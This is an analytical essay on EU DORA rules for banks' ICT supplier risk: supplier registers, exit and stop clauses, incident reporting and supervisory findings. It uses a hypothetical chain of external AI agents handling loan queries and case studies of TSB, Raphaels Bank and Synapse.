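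It is also harder to keep records accurate for a whole chain of suppliers than for a single supplier. Suppose a bank records each link correctly 90% of the time, and mistakes in different links are unrelated. It would then get every link right in about 66% of four-link chains (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). To raise that to 95%, it would need to record each link correctly about 98.7% of the time.

The 90% figure is invented, and real errors may be related. If they all came from servicing companies that sent the bank bad lists, they would fall in the same chains, and more than 66% of chains would be completely right. But the lower links are probably recorded less accurately than the first, since a bank knows whom it pays and has to ask about everyone else. If accuracy were 99% for the direct supplier, then 95%, 85% and 75% for the links below it, only about 60% of four-link chains would be completely right.

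An entry can also go out of date within a month of the bank making it. The registers that Luxembourg firms submitted in February and March 2026 described their contracts as of 31 December 2025. Dutch firms could send corrections until 30 April, according to a question-and-answer document from the AFM (2026). If the next collection follows a similar calendar, the authorities' data will be more than a year old when they replace it. The bank's own copy should be more current, because the regulation requires firms to review their entries regularly and correct errors promptly. Annual snapshots are adequate for a five-year data-centre contract, but they would miss an external agent that joined a chain in January and left in November.

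### Is the paperwork worth it?

Banks have complained about the work. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks and other firms in wholesale markets, described its members' experience in *DORA Register of Information* (2025). National authorities set different deadlines, used different file formats and interpreted the checks differently. Some rejected a file at the first error without reviewing the rest, so a firm could fix one error and then learn of another. Many common errors were minor technical ones, such as a capital letter where the system required a lowercase one. Shortly before the real submission, the EBA withdrew the tool that firms had used in the trial, so they had to build their own.

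Much of this criticism is about how the authorities collected the registers. AFME proposed a single EU template, a shared place to test files and clearer error messages. These changes would make the register cheaper to produce without removing any information from it. The Dutch figures suggest that some of the first-year trouble was temporary.

AFME's complaint about identifiers is harder to answer. LEIs are mandatory for the register, but suppliers generally have no duty to get one. A bank may spend weeks asking a foreign software company to get a code that the company needs for nothing else. AFME wanted authorities to treat a missing LEI as a fault to correct over time, not as grounds for rejection. That seems reasonable for a small supplier, provided the bank gives the supplier's legal name and country. But without a common identifier, the ESAs would struggle to tell whether 300 banks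 depended on one company or on several with similar names.

Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* explains that the authorities used the registers from spring 2025 to identify the first critical providers, the suppliers now under direct EU oversight. The ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) counted nineteen. No single bank could have produced that list, because each sees only its own suppliers.

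This is a strong argument for collecting suppliers' identities and the links between them, but a weaker one for collecting the other fields. The grades for substitutability and exit matter mainly if the bank uses them in its own decisions, which is presumably why the CSSF told firms to treat the register as a central risk-management tool. A bank that pays a contractor to fill in the tables every March but doesn't use them bears most of the cost and gets little of the benefit.

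Pooling the registers could also help supervisors check their accuracy. Suppose fifty banks use the same servicing company for the same service, and forty-nine list the same cloud company as its supplier while the fiftieth lists a different one. The fiftieth bank may have a special arrangement, but its entry may be wrong, so a supervisor would have good reason to ask about it.

### What a register of external agents could hold

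A relying firm outside finance could borrow much of this design, keeping the company identifiers, functions, ranks and exit fields. It would also add entries for the software, because an LEI identifies only a legal entity. If a credit-data company ran one agent that reads public records and another that can change a customer's file, both would be listed under the same LEI.

| Entry in the supplier register | Equivalent for an external agent |
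|---|---|
| Supplier's LEI or EUID | The operator's identifier, plus a separate one for the agent |
| Type of ICT service | The agent's task, its tools and what it may read or change |
| Subcontractor and rank | The model's developer and every company whose agents it may call |
| Start and end dates | The same, plus the date of each new model version |
| Substitutability and exit plan | The same, plus whom to contact to stop the agent |

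*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes giving agents IDs that could carry information such as certifications and a link to a person or company with legal responsibility. The bank could use such an ID to ask who was answerable for an agent. The ID would not prove that the agent was competent, just as an LEI does not prove that a supplier is solvent.

In 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, a set of technical rules that let agents from different companies exchange tasks. Under these rules, an agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a file that describes the agent's skills and gives its network address and login method. These cards would save the bank from typing some register entries by hand. But operators write their own cards, and the rules let them keep an agent's inner workings private. The card need not name the model or the other agents that the agent uses, which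 are the entries the bank finds hardest to obtain.

Public indexes of agents can help a bank choose a product, but they don't show whether its servicing company uses any of the agents listed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, described 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found that most developers disclosed little about safety and evaluations.

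### A list of contracts and a log of calls

Even a complete register shows only which companies may take part in the work. To find out which ones did, the bank needs a log of each call between different companies' agents. An entry might give the time, the two agents, the model version and a case number for the borrower's query.

The register and the log would both matter to the borrower whom the credit-data company's agent mistook for someone with the same name. The bank could learn from the register that the credit-data company was an approved subcontractor and that the servicing company had identified an alternative. The log could show which model version produced the wrong summary and which other borrowers received answers from it that week. The bank would need to identify those borrowers to correct the mistakes, and it could not do so from the register.

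Logs are far bigger than registers. If 5,000 borrowers ask questions each day, and each question leads to three calls between companies, the log gains about 5.5 million entries a year, while the supply-chain table for the same service still has four rows. Each company would normally record only its own calls. To reconstruct the whole sequence, the companies would have to pass the same case number down the chain and share their entries afterwards. They should avoid copying the borrower's financial details into every log, since that would create more places where the details could leak.

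The bank could then compare the log with the register every night. If a company appeared in the log but not in the register, either the register was out of date or an agent had used a supplier that nobody had approved. If a company in the register had received no calls for six months, its entry might be obsolete, or the company might be a reserve supplier that the bank ought to test. This comparison would catch many changes within a day, before the next annual collection. It would miss any call that a company failed to log, so the bank would still need the right to inspect the companies' systems.

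## Can a firm stop or leave a supplier in time?

Suppose the nightly comparison of the log with the register shows that a company nobody approved has been handling borrowers' data. The bank could suspend the service at once, end the contract, or move the work to another supplier or its own staff. Each response needs its own preparation, though a "right to exit" may sound as if it covers all three. For example, a bank might be able to suspend a service within minutes but still have nobody else to do the work a year later.

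In DORA, the European Union set detailed rules on ending contracts and moving work, and said much less about suspension.

| Power | What the bank does | What DORA requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stops using the service while the contract continues | Network connections that the bank can cut instantly, but no suspension clause | Customers have no service, and some work is half done |
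| Termination | Ends the contract | Four grounds for ending any ICT contract, and minimum notice periods | Nobody else is ready to do the work |
| Exit | Moves the work and the data | For critical or important functions, a transition period and a tested exit plan | The plan takes too long or depends on a supplier that has no room |

### Suspending a service

Article 9 of DORA requires banks to design their network connections so that they can cut them instantly and stop a problem from spreading. This lets a bank shut out a supplier, but it doesn't determine what the bank still owes the supplier. Article 30 lists the terms that an ICT contract must contain, and they don't include a right to suspend the service. If the contract guarantees the servicing company a minimum number of queries a month, the bank could cut the connection and still have to pay for them.

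The closest provision in Article 30 to a right to stop the service covers critical or important functions. It requires the contract to set precise performance targets, so that the bank can have failures corrected "without undue delay". But an agent can meet its targets for speed and availability while giving borrowers wrong answers. A bank that wants to stop the service before the cause of a problem is settled has to negotiate that right itself.

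Supervisors can also order banks to suspend a critical provider's service, as a last resort, until the provider deals with risks that its Lead Overseer has identified. The supervisor must first warn the bank that it may order a suspension within 60 days. It must also consider whether the suspension would endanger the bank's own operations, and give the bank time to carry out its exit plan. This procedure can press a supplier to fix a known weakness, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that has just started misleading borrowers.

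Suppliers can also suspend service to banks. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *New ECB Guidelines on Outsourcing Cloud Services*, cloud companies tend to have wider rights to suspend or terminate than traditional outsourcing suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB) therefore proposed in its 2024 draft guide that banks' continuity plans should cover suspension or termination by the supplier.

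### Ending the contract and proving the grounds

Article 28 of DORA requires banks to make sure that they can end any ICT contract, however minor the service, in four situations:

- The supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract.
- The bank's monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance, such as a material change in its situation.
- There is evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages technology risk, particularly in how it protects data.
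- The arrangement prevents the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

The grounds for leaving over a change of subcontractor come on top of these.

A bank will usually need evidence to use one of these grounds, and it can get it through an audit. For critical or important functions, the contract must give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The bank must decide in advance how often to audit and which areas to cover, and for complex technology it must check that its auditors have the right skills. Auditors of a loan-query agent would need to know how to read its logs and build test cases.

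Banks don't always use these rights. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) analysed contracts that the euro area's largest banks had in place at the end of 2022. The banks rated 12% of their critical contracts as not complying with the EBA's outsourcing guidelines, and about 60% of those had gone without an audit for three years. The ECB warned that the true rate might be higher, since the banks were assessing themselves. A year later, the banks rated 9.9% as non-compliant. The audit figure covers only contracts that banks already considered deficient, so we can infer little from it about how often banks audit contracts in general, but audits would be particularly useful for those contracts.

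A bank that audits a supplier before signing may find no working controls to test. In comments on the ECB's draft guide, the German banking industry committee, GBIC (2024), said that suppliers normally set up the required controls only once they want to work with a bank. The committee wanted this early audit to be best practice rather than mandatory. That is reasonable if the bank does audit after the service starts, though leaving is more expensive by then.

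In July 2025, the ECB published the final version of its guide on outsourcing cloud services, which explains what it expects of the banks it supervises under DORA and the older banking rules on governance (ECB, 2025). According to a summary by the consultancy iason (2025), termination rights should cover changes in the cloud company's performance, ownership or legal jurisdiction. Banks should also monitor the service with tools that don't come from the cloud company, and could share audits with other banks. For example, ten banks that use the same provider could send one team of specialists to audit it instead of ten teams of generalists.

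### Moving the work elsewhere

DORA requires banks to have exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. A bank must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or giving customers a worse service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to remove its data from the old supplier and transfer it securely to a new one or back in-house. It must also document the exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

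The contract has to support the plan. For critical or important functions, it must include an "adequate" transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. For every ICT service, it must entitle the bank to get its data back in an easily accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier fails.

DORA doesn't say how long a transition may take. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* suggests checking whether the bank can move the service within the time that the function relying on it can be down. For cloud services, the ECB's guide adds that exit strategies should work through particular scenarios and plan for costs and resources, according to iason. The 2024 draft of the guide also listed critical milestones, the tasks and skills required, and estimates of time and cost, according to DLA Piper.

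For services outside DORA, the EBA's new guidelines (EBA/GL/2026/09) call for detailed exit planning when an arrangement supports a critical or important function, according to Morrison Foerster. The 2025 draft also covered termination rights, according to Mondaq's *Third party risk management*. A bank therefore has to plan how it would leave an important loan-servicing company, whether that company uses software or staff to answer borrowers.

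The German Banking Industry Committee's *EBA Draft Guidelines on the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) objects to the draft guidelines' call for extensive termination rights in every arrangement, regardless of its importance. It argues that this goes beyond DORA and would make negotiations difficult, especially with smaller suppliers. The comparison with DORA is debatable, because the four grounds for termination in Article 28 also apply to minor ICT services. But the concern about negotiations is fair, since a bank could spend weeks negotiating the right to leave a small supplier that it could replace in a few days.

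### How many suppliers could banks replace?

The ECB collects outsourcing registers in which the large banks it supervises directly rate how hard each supplier would be to replace. The ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) gives these ratings for critical contracts with outside companies, measured by value.

| Banks' own rating | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace | 20.3% | 17.7% |
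| Difficult to replace | 67.2% | 73.7% |
| Impossible to replace | 12.5% | 8.6% |

Contracts that were difficult or impossible to replace made up 82% of the value at the end of 2023, up from 80%. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), 95% of this group would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. So for roughly 78% of the value, banks expected difficulty whether they changed supplier or did the work themselves.

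At the end of 2022, banks rated only 5% of their critical external contracts as impossible to replace, but these made up 12.5% of the total value. The average irreplaceable contract was therefore about two and a half times as large as the average critical one. Half of the critical contracts supported time-critical operations, where even a short gap between suppliers would matter.

These are banks' opinions, and few banks will have tested them by leaving a supplier. "Difficult" could mean three months of work or three years. The "impossible" share might have fallen because new competitors appeared, or only because banks chose a milder word. The figures also predate DORA's application and cover all kinds of outsourcing, so they can't show how hard an AI agent would be to replace.

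There is less evidence on exit plans. There seems to be no official count of how many plans banks have tested, and the register of information records only whether a plan exists. In the ECB's 2023 review of technology risk, 19% of institutions reported weaknesses in drafting contingency and exit plans. *The First Year of DORA* (Schmeisser, 2026) cites findings from the German supervisor BaFin that many ICT contracts had no exit plan and many had not yet been updated for DORA. Schmeisser wrote it for a company that sells exit-plan templates and so has an interest in the problem, but the ECB reports something similar. In *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*, Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote that some banks were behind on renegotiating contracts and on continuity planning. The ECB planned to check their progress through on-site inspections.

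### Why a written plan can fail

Timetables are a common weakness in exit plans. RegTech Analyst describes legal teams that finish their part early and leave the operations staff with a schedule they can't meet. Suppose the contract gives the bank a six-month transition, but choosing a new servicing company takes three months, negotiating two, moving the data four, and running both services side by side three. The move takes twelve months, and the old supplier has no duty to help for the last six.

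Data can arrive on time and still be of little use if the new supplier doesn't understand it. The servicing company might return a spreadsheet of past requests that anyone can open, with thousands of cases marked "P2". If nobody outside the company knows that P2 means "refused, but may apply again in 30 days", the new supplier will turn those borrowers away. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch and has capped the notice customers must give at two months. That makes it easier to get the files out, but somebody still has to explain the codes in them.

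The bank may also lack the staff to take the work back. If it handed its loan queries to a supplier six years ago, the employees who knew how to judge a request for payment relief have probably moved on. A plan to bring the service back in-house then depends on hiring and training a department during an emergency.

Sometimes the alternative supplier isn't equivalent. A second credit-data company might hold records on only two-thirds of the bank's borrowers, or its agent might run on a model from the same developer as the first company's agent. The bank would also need to repeat its tests on a replacement AI agent, because another model can respond differently to the same instructions. Moving to the replacement can also cause an outage, as a move did at the British bank TSB in 2018.

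Even a good plan may fail if other banks need theirs at the same time. Suppose 40 banks use the same servicing company and all name the same competitor as their fallback, but the competitor can take on only four new banks a quarter. Each bank could rehearse its own move successfully, but if the servicing company failed, the last banks in the queue would wait two and a half years. A bank can't find this flaw by testing only its own plan. Supervisors could look for it, and BaFin says it takes a particular interest in concentrations around suppliers whose services would be hard to replace.

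A bank can test parts of its exit plan cheaply. It could ask the supplier for a full export of the data and have another company load it. It could also send 5% of real loan queries to a second supplier every month, which would keep a working connection and a signed contract ready. These tests cost more than writing a plan, and DORA doesn't specify how much testing is "sufficient".

### Are termination rights any use against very large suppliers?

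Many people in the industry doubt that a bank would ever use its termination right against a big cloud company. Moving could cost the bank far more than putting up with a breach, and the supplier knows this. DORA requires the ESAs to consider this problem when they decide which suppliers to designate as critical, by assessing whether real alternatives exist and how much time, money and risk a move would involve.

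Suppose poor service costs a bank €2 million a year, and leaving the supplier would cost €20 million. The bank would need ten years to recover the cost of leaving, so a threat to leave would be believable only in a disaster, such as a breach so serious that customers or supervisors demanded that the bank leave.

Defenders of these rights reply that a bank can benefit from them without using them. A right to leave gives the bank bargaining power when the contract is up for renewal. The bank can also move part of the work, or place new work elsewhere, which costs less than leaving completely. Preparing to leave forces the bank to find out where its data is and who could replace the supplier. If that preparation cut the cost of leaving from €20 million to €5 million, the bank in the example would recover the €5 million in two and a half years, and the supplier would have more reason to listen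 to the bank.

The argument about planning seems stronger to me than the one about bargaining.

There seems to be no public evidence of how often banks have won better terms by threatening to leave. But a bank needs a way out even if it never wants to end the contract, because the supplier may go bankrupt or withdraw the service. An exit plan helps in these cases if the bank has tested it.

### Stopping the loan agent halfway

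In the loan query, the bank can use all three powers against the servicing company but none against the credit-data company, because it has no contract with that company for this work. If the servicing company is slow to stop calling the credit-data company's agent, the bank can only suspend the whole service.

Stopping the servicing company's agent doesn't necessarily stop the others. The credit-data company's agent may keep working on a request it has already received, perhaps calling further agents, because nobody has told it that the bank no longer wants the answer.

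The consequences are worse if the agent can take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose it can grant payment pauses, and a borrower qualifies for one. The agent changes the repayment dates in her loan record, cancels the next two direct debits, reports the pause to the credit-data company, and sends her a confirmation. The effect on the borrower depends on when in this sequence the bank stops the agent.

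| Last step the agent completed | What happens if nobody finishes the job |
|---|---|
| Changed the repayment dates | The bank collects a payment that its own records say she doesn't owe |
| Cancelled the direct debits | The credit-data company sees two missed payments and may record her as in arrears |
| Told the credit-data company | She has her pause but no confirmation, so she may apply again |

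The number of such cases depends on how long each one stays open. If 5,000 borrowers apply over a ten-hour day and the agent needs six minutes for each, about 50 cases are open at any moment. Staff could resolve those in an afternoon. If each case waits a full day for another company's reply, about 5,000 are open, and the bank needs a reliable list of them and software to work through it.

Under DORA, a bank that activates its continuity plans must keep accessible records of activities before and during the disruption. When it recovers, it must check and reconcile its data, including data it reconstructs from outside parties. These duties don't bind the credit-data company, so the bank depends on the contracts that link them to get that company's records.

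Restarting carries risks too. An agent that repeats its last step might cancel a third direct debit. It may also work out a different procedure the second time and skip a step it had left unfinished. The bank therefore needs to settle the open cases before the agent returns to them.

### A minimum stop-and-restart clause

A contract for an external agent could deal with most of these problems in one clause, which would need at least the following terms:

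1. **Authority.** Named people at the bank can order a stop at any hour without first proving a breach. The clause says what the bank still pays during the stop.
2. **Scope.** The bank can stop the whole service, one type of action or one subcontractor. It could let the agent keep answering questions, for example, but forbid it to change repayment dates.
3. **Deadline.** The supplier must stop new tasks and further actions within a set number of minutes.
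4. **The rest of the chain.** The supplier must pass the order to every company working on an open task, and report which of them have confirmed that they stopped. Its contracts with subcontractors must contain the same duty.
5. **Open cases.** Within an hour, say, the supplier must list every unfinished case, with the last completed action, any pending ones, and the companies that hold the borrower's data.
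6. **Repairs.** The clause states who completes or reverses each unfinished action, who pays, and who answers borrowers in the meantime. All the companies keep their logs.
7. **Restart.** The agent resumes only when the bank agrees, after tests and with a small number of cases at first. Each action carries a unique number, so that the receiving system can reject a repeat.
8. **Rehearsal and exit.** The parties practise a stop at least once a year. If a suspension lasts longer than an agreed period, the bank may terminate and the transition period begins.

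The AI developer at the end of the chain may refuse these terms, as it may refuse inspections. But the clause only requires the credit-data company to stop sending the bank's cases to the developer's model. The credit-data company can do that by itself, without the developer stopping the model for everyone.

The time limits should depend on how much harm the agent could do. If an agent gives the wrong opening hours, the bank can wait until Monday to act. But an agent that changes 500 repayment schedules an hour could affect 250 borrowers in 30 minutes, so the bank might insist on a five-minute limit, which would cut the number to about 42.

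## What do inspections, incidents and fines show?

A bank can use a stop clause only after it learns that something has gone wrong. Public records give some idea of how often suppliers fail banks and what the banks had neglected beforehand. The ESAs now publish yearly figures on serious technology failures in EU finance, the ECB publishes the results of its reviews of large banks, and UK regulators publish detailed notices when they fine a bank. These records are good evidence of how trouble at a supplier reaches a bank's customers, but much weaker evidence of whether rules about suppliers prevent it.

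### How quickly a bank must report

Under DORA, banks and other financial entities must report every "major" incident to their supervisors. An incident is major if it badly affects the systems behind a critical or important function. Detailed rules set thresholds for factors such as how long a service is down, how many clients and transactions are affected, and how much money the firm loses. The firm reports in three stages, on a timetable summarised in the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026).

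Suppose the bank in the loan example learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that the credit-data company's agent has been mixing up borrowers who share a name. At 2 p.m. the bank decides that the incident is major.

| Report | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | Monday, 6 p.m. |
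| Intermediate report, with more detail | 72 hours after the initial notification | Thursday, 6 p.m. |
| Final report, with the root cause | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month after that Thursday |

The 24-hour limit keeps the bank from gaining time by delaying the classification. But the 24 hours start only when the bank learns of the fault. Suppose the credit-data company noticed the mix-ups the Wednesday before, and the news reached the bank through the servicing company on Monday. The bank could meet every deadline even though another company had known about the fault for five days. If the service handles 5,000 queries a day and gets 1% of them wrong, about 250 borrowers would have received wrong answers in that time. The contracts down the chain therefore need much shorter reporting deadlines.

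### The incidents of 2025

Financial entities reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per entity covered by DORA. More than 60% happened at banks, which averaged 0.57 each, and another 16% at payment firms. Banks and payment firms were already used to reporting serious incidents, having done so under an older payments law since 2018, and customers notice quickly when a banking app stops working. The European Supervisory Authorities don't regard the higher figures for banks as a sign that they are worse run than insurers.

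The firms attributed 29% of the incidents, about 980, to a failure at a third party. Nearly a third of the incidents (1,056) affected more than one country, and 8% of all incidents affected more than ten.

In the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), only 10% of incidents were related to cybersecurity. The most common methods in those were flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working (33%) and stealing or altering data (31%). Half of all incidents had a system failure or malfunction among their causes, while 19% involved a process failure and 12% a human error. A bank that asks a supplier only about cyberattacks therefore neglects the more common danger of system failure. The balance may change. When the ESAs published the figures, they urged firms to strengthen their security because of recent progress in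 AI-driven tools.

Most incidents did limited harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. About 32% affected no transactions and 26% affected fewer than 1,000, while 30 incidents affected more than a million transactions. Fewer than 18% affected other financial firms. The ESAs suggest that early detection and quick repairs often contained the damage. That is plausible, but the definition of "major" also helps explain the low figures, because a long outage can help a fault qualify even if few people were using the service.

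The ECB's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026) found that around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third-party provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). This is lower than the ESAs' 29%, but the two figures don't contradict each other. The ECB looked only at euro area banks, while the ESAs covered every type of financial entity in the EU and defined third parties broadly.

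### Why the 29% is a rough figure

The ESAs count technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure providers as third parties. Two of the largest events of 2025 fell under this broad definition. On 27 February, a faulty storage component stopped the central banks' own payment system for about ten hours and their securities settlement system for about eight. On 28 April, Spain and Portugal had a blackout. Banks' data centres kept running on generators, but many branches closed and customers couldn't get online. A bank can't prevent either kind of event with a better outsourcing contract, and it can't realistically switch to another central bank.

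The ESAs also left out roughly 600 incidents, about 15% of those that firms notified in 2025, because they had received no final report on them by 5 February 2026. If none of these began with a third party, the third-party share of all notified incidents would be about 25%, and if all of them did, it would be about 40%. Some reports will have been missing because the incident happened in late December, but third-party incidents could well be overrepresented, since a bank may have to wait for its supplier to work out what went wrong. Nobody has published how many of the missing incidents began with a third party.

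A larger distortion arises because the ESAs count each affected firm's report separately, so one failure at a supplier that serves many small banks can produce dozens of incidents. If a payment processor fails once and 40 banks report it, while another 20 banks each report a fault of their own, third parties account for 40 of the 60 reports (67%) but only one of the 21 events (5%). Counting events is the better way to judge whether suppliers break down more often than banks do, although counting reports better shows how many firms a failure hurt.

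Firms also filled in the forms differently. The total for one small sector, which includes trade repositories, is too high because one firm applied the criteria in its own way for much of the year. The authorities suspect that banks under-reported payment-related incidents, perhaps because they ticked only one box when several applied.

The cost data are worse. Firms reported no cost for almost 40% of incidents and less than €1,000 for another 10% or so. They are meant to include staff time spent handling the incident, so it is hard to see how a bank could repair a major failure and write three reports at no cost. Some firms also entered a date instead of an amount when asked how much money they had recovered.

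These figures would probably also understate the kind of harm an AI agent does. The great majority of incidents qualified as major because of downtime or the number of clients and transactions affected. Wrong answers from an agent that stays online might go unreported for months because nobody at the bank would have noticed them.

### What the ECB finds when it reviews banks

Supervisors look for weaknesses before they cause an incident. Every year, the ECB reviews the large banks it supervises directly and scores each one on the risks it runs, in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. Some of the evidence comes from on-site inspections, in which a team examines the bank's records and systems.

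The ECB published the results of the 2026 review, which covered 108 banks, on 19 November, according to the Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). The ECB found deficiencies in ICT and cybersecurity at 92% of the banks, or about 99. Walker's *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. Those scores were presumably for operational and technology risk, because only about a quarter of banks had been in the weakest categories overall the year before.

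The 92% covers banks with weaknesses in digital security, in the management of outside suppliers or in controls over their own systems, according to the Italian news site Finanza.com's *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026). A bank with excellent supplier contracts but a badly protected database would count, so the number of banks with a supplier weakness could be anywhere from a handful to 99.

On outsourcing specifically, large banks judged that 9.9% of their own critical contracts fell short of the EBA's guidelines at the end of 2023. This isn't directly comparable with the 92% in the ECB's review, because it is a share of contracts rather than banks. If a bank has 30 critical contracts, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling short, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. A large bank with hundreds of systems and suppliers would need to be nearly perfect to have no deficiencies.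 The severity of the findings therefore matters more than how many banks have any.

A year earlier, the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) gave some idea of how severe the problems were. Scores for operational and IT risk had stayed fairly stable across the 105 banks it covered, and the ECB had ordered banks to correct shortcomings that included problems with keeping IT running in a crisis. It used legally binding measures where inspections had found severe weaknesses. It also told banks to step up their efforts to repair known weaknesses in their cyber resilience and third-party arrangements, which their supervisor had already pointed out to at least some of them. The ECB warned that many banks depended heavily on critical suppliers outside the EU.

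The ECB publishes its results in aggregate, so they don't show what a particular bank failed to do. UK regulators name the bank and describe what happened. The two cases below predate DORA and arose under British rules, but those rules also left the bank responsible for outsourced work.

### TSB and its sister company

TSB is a British bank that used to belong to Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015, TSB still rented its computer systems from Lloyds. It planned to move to its own platform, which Sabadell's technology company, Sabis, would build and run. Sabis relied on 85 subcontractors.

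TSB made the main move of customer data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but the platform began to fail immediately. The problems affected every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not get back to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in redress, according to PQ Magazine.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees their treatment of customers. Both investigated and found that TSB had not properly managed the risks of outsourcing to Sabis. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), dated 20 December 2022, places the breaches between December 2015 and December 2018, so they began more than two years before the move. The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) of the same day added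 £29.75 million. Without a 30% discount for settling, the fines would have totalled £69.5 million.

The PRA also fined an individual, TSB's chief information officer Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing adequately, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*. Abarca was responsible for the bank's relationship with Sabis's British arm and shared responsibility with another senior manager for complying with the outsourcing rules, according to the PRA. One of his failings, according to the Bank of England, was assuring TSB's board that the supplier was ready without properly considering whether to investigate further.

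For that assurance, the board relied on Abarca, who relied on Sabis, which relied on its 85 subcontractors. If each subcontractor had a 99% chance of being ready, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them were ready would be only about 43%. This calculation overstates the danger because not every subcontractor was vital, but reassuring answers from each company would still not have been enough to show that the whole platform was ready.

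Testing could have replaced some of that trust. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB's board, reported in 2019 that the performance tests had covered only one of the two data centres that were to run the platform. Anyone who asked whether the platform had been tested would have been told yes, so it would have been more useful to ask which parts had not been tested.

TSB may have found it harder to press a sister company for evidence than an outside supplier, since Sabadell owned both and wanted the migration to happen. DORA addresses this problem by applying the same framework to group companies as to outside suppliers. TSB probably didn't need a fine to understand the stakes. In its 2018 results, it put the costs that followed the migration at about £330 million, nearly seven times what regulators later fined it.

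### Raphaels Bank on Christmas Eve

Raphaels was a much smaller British bank that issued prepaid and charge cards. It depended on a card processor, a company whose computers approve or decline each purchase. On 24 December 2015, the processor's systems failed for more than eight hours, and 3,367 customers could not use their cards in shops, at cash machines or online. They attempted 5,356 transactions, worth £558,400.

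In May 2019 the PRA and the FCA issued notices setting out what had gone wrong. Raphaels had no adequate process for finding out how its suppliers would keep the cards working during a disruption. It also had no process for identifying which outsourced services were critical, and it had checked its suppliers poorly before and after hiring them. The regulators thought the bank should have known about these weaknesses since April 2014, about 20 months before the outage.

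Raphaels could have found out how long the cards might be out of action and made arrangements for customers in the meantime. The regulators didn't expect it to prevent every computer failure at another company, which no bank can do. A processor with a sound plan for restoring its own computers may still leave a small client's cards until last, so the bank has to ask what the plan would do for the bank's customers.

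Raphaels' fines came to £1,887,252, or about £560 for each customer who couldn't use a card, while TSB's came to about £9 per customer. One reason for the difference is that Raphaels had been fined before. In November 2015, weeks before the outage, the PRA fined it about £1.28 million for other outsourcing failures. That was too late to prevent the Christmas Eve outage, but the failings described in the later notices lasted until December 2016, so at this bank, at least, a fine did not lead to quick repairs. Fines are also a poor measure of harm, because regulators adjust them for a firm's size, record and willingness to settle.

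### Synapse and the missing money

The failure of the American company Synapse in 2024 had more to do with bookkeeping than with broken technology. Synapse was an intermediary between banks and finance apps such as Yotta and Juno. Customers saw their balances in the apps, but their money sat at several banks in accounts that each held many people's funds. Synapse kept the detailed ledger of who owned what.

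Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May it shut off access to a system that one of the banks, Evolve, used to process transactions, and Evolve froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. The court appointed a trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures American bank deposits. In June she reported that the banks held only about $180 million for these customers. She estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million.

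The banks couldn't just pay out the money they held. Suppose the ledger lists three customers with $500, $300 and $200, but the pooled account holds only $700. The missing $300 might be at another bank, somebody might have spent it, or the ledger might still be counting money that a customer has withdrawn. The correct payment to each customer depends on which explanation is true, and a bank that pays the first customer in full may have too little left for the other two. With four banks, several apps and years of transfers between them, the records took many months to reconcile.

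Deposit insurance did not help, because it pays out only when a bank fails, and no bank had failed. Many customers had seen the FDIC's name in an app and assumed they were insured in this situation.

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed requiring banks to keep records of the individual owners behind such pooled accounts and check them against the balances every day. This would cost little compared with the harm it addresses. A clerk who finds a $300 mismatch the same night has only one day's transactions to search, but after three years there might be a million.

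Synapse is an imperfect precedent for DORA because American law applied and the banks were holding money for an intermediary's customers, not buying a service from it. But the banks depended on Synapse's records to know what they owed and to whom, and they discovered how poorly those records matched their own only when Synapse collapsed.

### Do supplier rules prevent failures?

It is too early to tell what effect DORA has had, and the available records would make it difficult even later. DORA began to apply to thousands of financial entities on the same day in January 2025, which left no similar group of EU banks outside the rules for comparison. Comparing incident totals before and after DORA is also unreliable. Many firms did not have to report incidents before, so a rise could mean only that more firms were reporting.

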